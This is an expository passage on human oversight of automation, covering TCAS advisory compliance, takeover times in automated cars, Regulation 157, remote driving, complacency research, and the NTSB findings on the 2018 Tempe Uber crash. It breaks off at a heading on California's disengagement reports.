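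On 1 July 2002 a DHL cargo plane and a Russian-built charter plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Fortune (2015) gives the death toll as 71. The charter crew had descended on an air traffic controller's instruction while their TCAS was issuing an advisory to climb. The DHL crew also descended, following their TCAS advisory.

A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert endangers one patient, but a pilot who overrides TCAS undermines the advice that the other crew is following. The pilot has only seconds to decide, and neither the pilot nor the controller is likely to know what the other aircraft's system has advised. The case for discretion is therefore much weaker than in a hospital or a court. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic agency, tells pilots to follow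 the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. American rules are slightly more flexible, letting a crew decline if it believes that the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if it can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it.

Pilots comply far less than the rule suggests. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who examined radar recordings from the core of European airspace for EUROCONTROL, concluded that crews often fly the advisories incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL's analysis found that only 38% of crews were complying correctly eight seconds after the first advisory. Nearly 24% were not following it, and 33% were moving in the opposite direction. An earlier EUROCONTROL study, which Fortune describes, found that roughly 25% of responses were incorrect, and 36% for follow-up alarms.

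Radar shows how the aircraft moved but not what the crew had decided, so the 62% who did not comply correctly should not be read as an override rate. About half of the pilots told to climb or descend failed to reach the required vertical speed, and many of those were presumably trying to obey. The score also depends on the marking scheme. IATA describes a strict method, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the published thresholds, and a more lenient one, which gives credit to a pilot who has had to change vertical speed a great deal and hasn't finished. A flight that fails under the strict method could therefore pass under the lenient one.

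These figures also don't measure danger directly. None of the incidents in the earlier study led to an accident, and EUROCONTROL describes its later analysis as "not well placed" to determine whether poor compliance made flying less safe. Its investigators got nearer to an answer in 2015, when they reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close together. Seven were in the most serious category, and EUROCONTROL reports that in two of those seven a crew had not followed an advisory. Only chance prevented a collision in both cases. Two cases are too few to calculate a rate, but the rule exists to prevent outcomes like these.

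Some of the non-compliance may come from a lack of practice. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers the more demanding manoeuvres, in which one aircraft has to cross the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. In cases where a crew did not follow an advisory, about 5% of pilots reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. A crew that flies its first crossing descent in a real encounter may try to follow the advisory but perform the manoeuvre too slowly.

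## How people perform when they must take over

A pilot who means to follow an advisory can still fly it badly, and a driver who takes over from an automated car can still drive badly. The driver may also be less prepared, because a pilot is already at work in the cockpit, whereas the user of a Level 3 car may be reading a newspaper when the car signals them to take over. A person can do well on either the speed or the quality of the response and badly on the other.

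### From the alarm to a steady car

Suppose a Level 3 car is on a motorway, its user is reading a phone, and the car detects that its lane is closed ahead. The takeover runs through six steps, which overlap in practice:

1. The car issues a takeover request, and the user hears a tone, feels a vibration or sees a light.
2. The user looks up from the phone to the road.
3. The user works out where the lane closes, how fast the car is going and who is alongside.
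4. The user decides whether to brake or change lanes.
5. The user puts hands and feet back on the controls and begins to steer or brake.
6. The user steadies the car in its new lane or at its new speed.

Most experiments report the **takeover time**, which runs from the request (or from the appearance of the hazard, if the car makes no request) to the driver's first intervention. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that an intervention usually counts once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The measurement therefore ends during the fifth step, and a driver who swerves without looking after two seconds has a better takeover time than one who checks the mirror and moves over after four.

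Hands on the wheel are poor evidence that the third step is complete. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A car that gave up control as soon as it detected a grip on the wheel could hand over to a driver who did not yet know why they had to take over.

### Takeover times

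*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard baseline, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The extremes in response time reflect different tasks and time limits, and don't show that one group was less capable than another. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds.

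Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how drivers take over when the situation isn't urgent. Twenty-six people in a simulated car either read a newspaper or monitored the system until a prompt told them to resume driving. Claims Journal (2017) reports that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These are times for individual handovers, which vary more than group averages. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers want designers to plan for that range, not just for the average driver.

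Drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues quote the means for the most common warning times. On average, drivers took over after 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds of warning, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6, and 3.04 when they had 7. The time left after they took over still grew with longer warnings, from about 1.9 seconds to 4.0. A driver with a few seconds to spare may check the mirrors or shift in the seat first, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean the driver was unable to act sooner.

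Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 mean takeover times to separate the influences on them. Their baseline is an urgent takeover in a car of Level 3 or above, with an audible request and no other road users affecting the manoeuvre. The driver has free hands but is looking at something other than the road. The table gives the estimated mean takeover time when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

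| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Driver has to consider other road users | 2.58 seconds |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Request adds vibration | 1.80 seconds |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 seconds |

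"Urgent" here means an immediate risk of collision, with 8 seconds or less to spare, or an instruction to respond as fast as possible. Low urgency means no foreseeable collision, or at least 15 seconds to spare.

In the model, holding a device adds 0.56 seconds to takeover time, an increase of about a quarter. In experiments that compared the two conditions directly, the average difference was larger, at 1.33 seconds. Part of the delay may be physical, as Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to notice and understand the request. They conclude that drivers should not hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer alternative.

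Experience matters about as much. In an experiment, people responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the published averages probably understate how long a first takeover takes. On the road, a driver's first urgent takeover may come only after months of automated driving, and the loss of vigilance over that time worsens performance further.

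The averages also leave out some of the worst performances, because participants who never responded have no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel. They also caution that their analysis cannot support any general rule about how much time is safe.

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall average of 1.14. These cases probably come from trained test drivers who were watching the road and could skip most of the second and third steps, so they are not good evidence that real danger makes ordinary people twice as fast.

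### When a quick response is a poor one

The **time budget** is the time between the takeover request and the point that the automation cannot get past. In a 2013 experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, drivers travelling at 120 kilometres an hour took an average of 2.10 seconds to respond with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. Zhang and colleagues list this experiment among those in which short budgets produced fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. If a company advertises its drivers' short takeover times, those times could be short because its cars issue takeover requests late.

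Longer budgets help only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes much too long. A driver who gets a warning long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer for the manoeuvre itself:

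time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The average buffer, calculated from the time budgets that earlier studies recommended, is 6.00 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total is about 8.7 seconds, most of it for what happens after the person first touches the controls.

There is some reason to doubt the 6-second figure. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies with recommended budgets, and in eight of them the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. An experiment that finds 7 seconds better than 4 cannot show whether 9 would be better still. Two of the broader tests also led to different recommendations. One tried six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10, while the other tried four from 3 to 15 seconds and recommended 15.

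Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use and no accepted standard. A common one is the minimum **time to collision**, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. A driver can keep this figure high by braking very hard, but that is uncomfortable and can endanger the driver behind. A researcher using time to collision would therefore rate the takeover as good, while one who cares about comfort would rate it as bad.

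### The transition demand in Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the vehicle in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026). The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". In the text published by MarkLines, the system must hand over safely and be able to stop if the driver does not respond appropriately. While active, it must handle every situation, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time.

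The regulation also requires the system, when it issues a transition demand, to shut off any on-board display that the driver has been using for something other than driving, such as watching a film. This removes the distraction and gives the driver a cue that is hard to miss. The requirement does not address handheld phone use, which Zhang and colleagues found to cause the longest delays.

Whether drivers can respond in time depends on how long the car waits before it begins to stop. Xu and colleagues took ten seconds as typical in their motorway simulation. That looks generous compared with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, because it leaves over seven seconds for the manoeuvre. It is also the midpoint of the 5 to 15 seconds recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

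Ten seconds seems to leave less margin for slower people. In one study in that review, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond to a request that was not urgent, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 80 more than 10. The slowest participant in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed 25.7 seconds. On the figures that Xu and colleagues used, a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour would begin to brake after ten seconds and stop after twenty, so it would have been standing on the motorway for nearly six seconds when that person took over.

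That person might well have reacted sooner, because heavy braking is a cue and the experiment involved no hazard. Laboratory times therefore give only a rough idea of how often a car would have to stop by itself.

The interval is also limited by how far ahead the car can foresee the need for a takeover. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed under the regulation to 130 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). At that speed, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared covers nearly 580 metres. A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of a mattress falling off a lorry. The system has to deal with the mattress itself, and human response times are not a measure of its ability to do so.

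### Routine and urgent takeovers on the road

Takeover experiments usually stage a problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) instead collects 16,446 twenty-second recordings of ordinary takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. Each recording combines road video with data on the car's speed, its controls and the state of the assistance system, and is centred on the moment the system switched off. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without any request, so the recordings cannot show how quickly a Level 3 user who was doing something else would take over.

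Most of these takeovers were routine. In 9,863 of them, or 60%, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light.

Wang and Zhou looked for dangerous cases among 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). They checked nine indicators, including hard braking, sudden steering and a short time to collision. Reviewers then watched and labelled 749 cases, 13% of the total. In 43% of those, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had cut in.

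The 13% is the share of takeovers that the screening flagged, not the share that were dangerous. Four of the nine indicators flag the most extreme 2% of cases, so they would have flagged some takeovers even if every driver in the sample had braked and steered gently. The indicator that flagged the most takeovers, 253 of them, was a car's position more than 0.85 metres from the centre of its lane, which may be alarming beside a lorry but harmless on an empty road.

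The time-to-collision indicator is more informative because its threshold is fixed. Of the 3,662 takeovers with valid data, 142 (3.9%) were urgent by this measure, with a time to collision below 2 seconds at some point in the next five seconds. The other 2,119 had no valid reading, in many cases presumably because the car was not closing on anything. If none of those was urgent, the share falls to 2.5% of all screened takeovers.

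That estimate covers only the danger of hitting a vehicle ahead. It also depends on what happened after the driver acted. A driver who saw trouble early and braked in good time would never have reached the 2-second threshold, so some very good takeovers may be missing from the 142. The recordings also don't show how many of these takeovers were forced and how many were precautionary.

The sample is also limited to takeovers, so it leaves out missed interventions and the uneventful miles in between. Wang and Zhou point out that estimating how likely a takeover is would require continuous driving data. Some drivers contributed far more recordings than others, and people who volunteer such data may not drive like everyone else.

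The recordings provide much better evidence on the sixth step, stabilisation. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five before. Where the driver braked, the average time-to-collision curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that conflicts took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter lasted longer than five seconds.

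The arithmetic of braking explains much of this delay. Time to collision rises only when the car loses speed relative to the vehicle ahead at a rate greater than

(closing speed)² / gap

A driver who is 20 metres behind another car and closing at 8 metres per second must brake at 64 / 20 = 3.2 metres per second squared to stop the time to collision from falling. With gentler braking it is still falling, even though the takeover is complete by any definition based on response time. A falling value doesn't mean that a crash is certain, because the formula assumes constant speeds and the driver is changing them.

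Wang and Zhou also built a model of human braking from what drivers did after taking over, and compared it with the car's behaviour just before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than a human driver would have allowed, according to the model. Adding this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, but the finding fits the idea that many drivers step in because the car brakes later than they would, whether or not it would have stopped in time.

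### Taking over from a remote driver

A remote driver has to judge speed and distance from a screen, without feeling the car move. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied how people learn to do this at Vay, Hans's employer, whose staff drive cars from a control station with three screens. During training on the streets of Las Vegas, a safety driver sat in each car and took over when the remote driver made a mistake. The safety driver was taking over from a human, but the job was the same as it would be with a machine.

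The safety drivers corrected 25 remote drivers 183 times over 14,292 kilometres, or once every 78 kilometres. Hans and Adamy counted only cases in which they held the remote driver responsible, excluding technical failures and other people's bad driving. The most common cause was impatience or a late reaction towards other road users and obstacles, with 69 cases. Remote drivers left their lane 41 times, braked too late for a sign or signal 35 times, and misjudged a light that was turning red 14 times.

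The late braking illustrates the difference between noticing and acting. Trainees with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of those 35 cases. In 25 of the 27, they had seen the sign or signal and called it out, but did not brake well enough. The failure was at the fifth step, after they had noticed and understood. Nearly all of them would have passed a test that measured only whether remote drivers spot a stop sign.

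Corrections became much rarer over the first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. For the three most common types of error, the study's percentages imply 110 corrections in the 4,133 kilometres that people drove as beginners, or one every 38 kilometres, and 35 in the 10,159 kilometres they drove later, or one every 290. People also drove faster once they had more experience, averaging about 14 miles an hour compared with 11 as beginners, so slower driving does not explain the improvement.

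Some of the fall may have causes other than learning. All 25 people contributed to the first 200 kilometres, but only 16 contributed to the stretch from 500 to 800. If the weaker remote drivers left, the average would have improved even if nobody's driving did. The safety drivers may also have made fewer precautionary takeovers as they came to trust a colleague. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they cannot say whether each takeover was necessary, because they can show that the remote driver made a mistake but not that it would have led to danger.

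Vay's remote drivers had also followed the trip from the start, whereas a remote driver who takes over a stuck robotaxi has to work out the scene from scratch, usually with the car in an awkward spot.

### Five Tesla collisions

By the September 2026 release, Tesla had sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) 36 reports of robotaxi incidents. In five of them, a remote operator had taken control before the collision. The count comes from the news site Electrek, as reported by UA.News in *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

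| Date | City | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | The car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | The car hit a construction barrier at 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | The car hit a tree stump |
| August 2026 | Dallas | The car hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph after stopping between it and a concrete mixer |
| August 2026 | Austin | The car hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph |

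Other accounts of the NHTSA data agree with parts of this list. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the first two collisions and says a safety monitor was behind the wheel both times. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous &amp; Self Driving Vehicle News*, cites report 13781-15395, which formally classes a Model Y's crash as a remote-operator collision. This is probably the Houston crash, judging by its July date.

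All the known speeds are below the 10 miles an hour limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. Driving slowly reduces the damage, but it doesn't make remote driving easy. At Vay, 61% of the errors involving other road users and obstacles happened below 6 miles an hour, often at junctions. Even at 9 miles an hour, a signal delay of 300 milliseconds would make a remote driver brake 1.2 metres late.

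The first two collisions are harder to interpret because a monitor was present. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help because the car would not move, and the remote operator then drove it into the fence. Vay would have expected the person in the car to take over at that point. The monitor may have had too little time or assumed the remote operator could see the fence.

Tesla does not disclose how many times its remote operators have taken control, as UA.News notes, so we can't calculate a collision rate. Five collisions would mean a rate of one in 20 if the operators had taken control 100 times, but one in 2,000 if they had done so 10,000 times. Their share of the reports, 5 out of 36, is no substitute for a rate, because it would also rise if the cars had fewer collisions on their own.

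In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) cites remote operators "intervening 5 times" as a reason to doubt that the cars are Level 4. Those five are only the interventions that ended in a reported collision, and the total could be thousands. Remote driving is also compatible with Level 4 if the car has first reached a minimal risk condition by itself. A car wedged between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV may not have done so, but the number of collisions doesn't show whether it had.

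Even a count of interventions would need context. Remote operators take over when a car is stuck, so they drive disproportionately in places like alleys and building sites. A fair comparison would be with people who drove out of the same places from inside the car. UA.News reports that Waymo also has a tool for such cases, which lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle, though Waymo had used it only in training as of February 2026. The same speed limit would have slowed the Tesla cars that hit the fence and the barrier, but the ones that hit the SUV and the dumpster were already going slower than 2 miles an hour.

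## What happens to supervisors when interventions become rare

Vay's safety drivers had to correct a beginner about once every 38 kilometres, which regularly reminded them that they were needed. The supervisor of a good automated car may go weeks without having to intervene. When the intervention rate falls, the machine may have improved, the supervisor may have stopped watching, or both. The earlier takeover formula treated the machine's faults (*p*) and the person's alertness (*h*) as separate quantities. But people may become less alert because they rarely have to intervene, in which case improving the machine can make the overall result worse.

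### A better machine with a worse outcome

Suppose the software in a test fleet makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles, and the safety drivers miss 5% of them. An update cuts the errors to 20. With so little to correct, the drivers pay less attention and miss 30%. The last column shows what would have happened if they had stayed as alert as before.

| Per million miles (hypothetical) | Before the update | After, less alert | After, equally alert |
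|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that drivers miss | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Successful interventions | 95 | 14 | 19 |
| Unrescued errors | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The company's successful interventions would fall by 85%, from one in about 10,500 miles to one in about 71,000, while errors that nobody caught would rise by a fifth. Judged by interventions alone, the company would look better than a rival with the same software and alert drivers, who would step in 19 times.

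If the software makes a fifth as many dangerous errors but the share that drivers miss rises fivefold, here from 5% to 25%, the improvement brings no benefit. Further improvement eventually solves the problem. If the software made 4 dangerous errors per million miles, fewer would go uncorrected than at the start even if drivers missed all of them. The danger is greatest in between, when the software is good enough for people to stop watching but still makes errors that they need to catch.

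### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and to monitor the rest. The operator therefore keeps the hardest cases and loses the easy ones that used to provide practice.

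An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice when they have to take over. By then something has probably gone wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. An out-of-practice operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

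Supervisors' knowledge also fades, and some of it has to be current. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. A safety driver who has to act within seconds has no time for this, so they need to have been watching all along. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who caught some of their tool's errors, had also learned the job without it.

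Bainbridge cited studies of **vigilance**, the ability to keep looking for something that seldom happens, and put its limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training. By this argument, a low intervention count is a reason to increase the training budget rather than cut it. Bainbridge bases the argument on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly skill or attention declines.

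### Complacency in the laboratory

Researchers call it **complacency** when people monitor a machine less closely than they should because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether this has practical consequences. Their participants did other tasks by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and were supposed to catch any it missed. They caught far fewer when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

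But when participants had nothing to do except monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. This complicates Bainbridge's claim that effective monitoring is humanly impossible. Complacency in this experiment seems to have come from how people divided their attention between monitoring and other tasks. Supervisors outside the laboratory usually have something else to attend to, even if it is only a phone. They may also wait months for a failure, whereas an experimenter has to produce several in one session. Later experiments came closer to real conditions by including only one failure in three sessions. At realistic levels of reliability, people monitored badly and got worse as they became used to the system.

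A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. At the low end, a machine might only gather or interpret information, while at the high end it chooses an action and carries it out. The analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a correlation, which would be 1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to do the job themselves. People also tended to be less aware of the situation as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29.

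The individual results were much less consistent, with only five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown finding that more automation made it worse. The decline was steepest, at −0.90, where the machine went from interpreting information to choosing the action, but that figure seems to come from just two experiments. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students.

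Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing those 18 experiments reasonable but doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so a result from a simple task may not apply to a control room. Their argument is a good reason not to copy a miss rate from a student experiment into a safety case, but it doesn't show that real supervisors stay alert.

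Earlier findings on driver assistance are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the system was on, but others did not. Workload was similar to manual driving in some studies and at an unsuitable level in others. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), may explain part of the disagreement. It found that drivers using automation who took up other tasks were less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers were. Experiments that give drivers no other tasks may therefore miss the main danger.

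### Why people miss what they seldom see

Watching for a machine's errors is like looking for a knife in luggage or a tumour in a scan, because nearly everything the searcher sees is harmless. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, and described their performance as "disturbingly inaccurate" when the tools were rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers may miss 40% or more of targets when these appear in 10% of images or fewer.

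Targets can be far rarer than that. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* examined millions of searches from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players missed 73% of these, compared with 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rise from 5% to 30% in the hypothetical fleet doesn't look extreme by comparison, though players of a game have less at stake than safety drivers.

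Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, searchers usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. They seem to want more evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner. If safety drivers respond the same way, their precautionary takeovers will become rarer along with the forced ones, so the proportion of each may look normal.

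People may have missed some targets in these experiments because they saw the target but pressed the usual key too quickly. When researchers let people correct their last answer, they often fixed their own mistakes. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* instead attributes most misses to people ending their search before they have looked at the target. The disagreement matters less for driving, because a driver who notices a pedestrian a moment too late can't undo the mistake.

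Rarity also affects which errors people catch. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants watched for targets marked by colour and targets marked by orientation, and missed more of whichever kind was rarer. A safety driver whose car's most common error is braking late at traffic lights might likewise become good at catching that error and worse at catching others. A high total number of interventions would then be weak evidence of the driver's readiness for an unfamiliar fault.

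### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records in detail what the car and its operator did.

The operator sat alone in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road and the system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to note unusual events on a tablet. The car depended on her to take over in an emergency. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had designed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding, without alerting the operator during that second. If the software's maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that,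 it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, losing track of her movement each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins the one-second delay | Looks up at about this time |
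| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

Records from a streaming service show that the operator's phone had been playing a TV show for the whole trip. She had spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

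Her record gave little warning of this. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands, and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. About 19 minutes before the crash, and only about four minutes after the 26.5-second glance, the car alerted her that automated mode was ending, and she took the wheel three seconds later. The takeover log would have recorded a prompt response, even though she was watching television. A person can react well to an alert while failing to monitor, and in the final emergency the alert came too late.

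The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That may be right, but she began streaming before the car left the garage for public roads, so her attention did not simply fade over a long watch. The NTSB also wrote that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored it efficiently when they had no other task.

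Uber's own records are better evidence of a wider problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against phone use. It found them in video from inward-facing cameras, which it seldom reviewed except after a reported violation, so the true number may have been higher. Without comparable figures for people who drive manually, we can't say how much of this phone use was due to the automation.

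Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to monitor the driving and the other to record events. Uber then introduced the tablet, gave both tasks to a single operator, and used the change to put more test cars on the road. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the monitoring task, but found that removing the second person increased the demands on the first and took away a layer of protection. It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one.

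### Remedies

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. A chime three seconds into the operator's last glance would have sounded three seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that she had to be braking hard about two seconds before the impact, so she would have had about one second to respond, much less than the 2.15 seconds that Zhang and colleagues estimated for an urgent takeover by someone looking away. The chime might have reduced the speed of the impact, but it would probably not have prevented it. The reports would have been more useful, because she had already looked down for at least three seconds several times in the preceding minutes, and a supervisor could have called her back.

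A camera can detect where people look but not whether they understand what they see. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that in more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed, they had not looked at the area of the tumour. In many of the other cases, they presumably looked at the tumour but didn't recognise it. Feedback about people's eye movements did not improve their searches in that study. Camera monitoring should therefore reduce phone use more than daydreaming.

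Uber also brought back the second operator. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss the same error only 9% of the time, but the second person adds nothing if they both miss the same errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. In one of them, two people searched together, and detection did not improve. A second operator may still help by making the first less likely to watch television, an effect that search experiments don't measure.

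Practice in manual control has more support. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes occasionally returning control to the operator as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. Ordinary driving would keep basic skills fresh, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to recover from a strange fault. A simulator can teach that only if its designers have thought of the fault, so Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies for handling unforeseen faults. Companies that adopt manual practice would have to log these planned handovers separately, or the practice would look like a rise in disengagements.

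Inserting test events, such as a fake weapon in a scanned bag, makes targets less rare. Adding short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done was the only one of the seven attempts to improve search that worked. It also raised false alarms, so safety drivers who received similar training might make more precautionary takeovers. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. Deliberate failures would also be dangerous on a public road. It would be safer to send a remote assistant recorded scenes with known answers, mixed in with real requests.

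Such tests would also measure the share of errors that people miss, which can't be calculated from an intervention log. If an assistant misses 15 of 50 test cases, the best estimate is 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Testing more often would make the estimate more precise but the tests less realistic, because the assistant would no longer be looking for something rare.

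Shorter shifts may not keep operators attentive. Uber cut an operator's maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a break after two. That should reduce tiredness, but the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the Tempe crash. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, and her longest glance away came roughly 15 minutes after she reached public roads. If attention fades within half an hour, as Bainbridge believed, a break after two hours comes too late. Rotating people every 20 minutes might work in a control room but would be difficult in a moving car.

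Bainbridge thought the response to failures that develop within seconds had to be automatic. The Volvo in Tempe had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off in automated mode to prevent interference between the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors. Uber has kept the system on since it resumed testing in December 2018. Each warranted activation also records a danger that neither the main software nor the operator had dealt with in time.

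## Takeover counts as evidence of safety

Regulators want evidence of a test fleet's safety long before it has had enough crashes to compare with those of human drivers. For more than a decade, California used takeovers as that evidence. Every company that tested automated vehicles on the state's public roads had to report its disengagements once a year, and journalists ranked the companies by these reports. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement and adopted other measures.

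### What California counted

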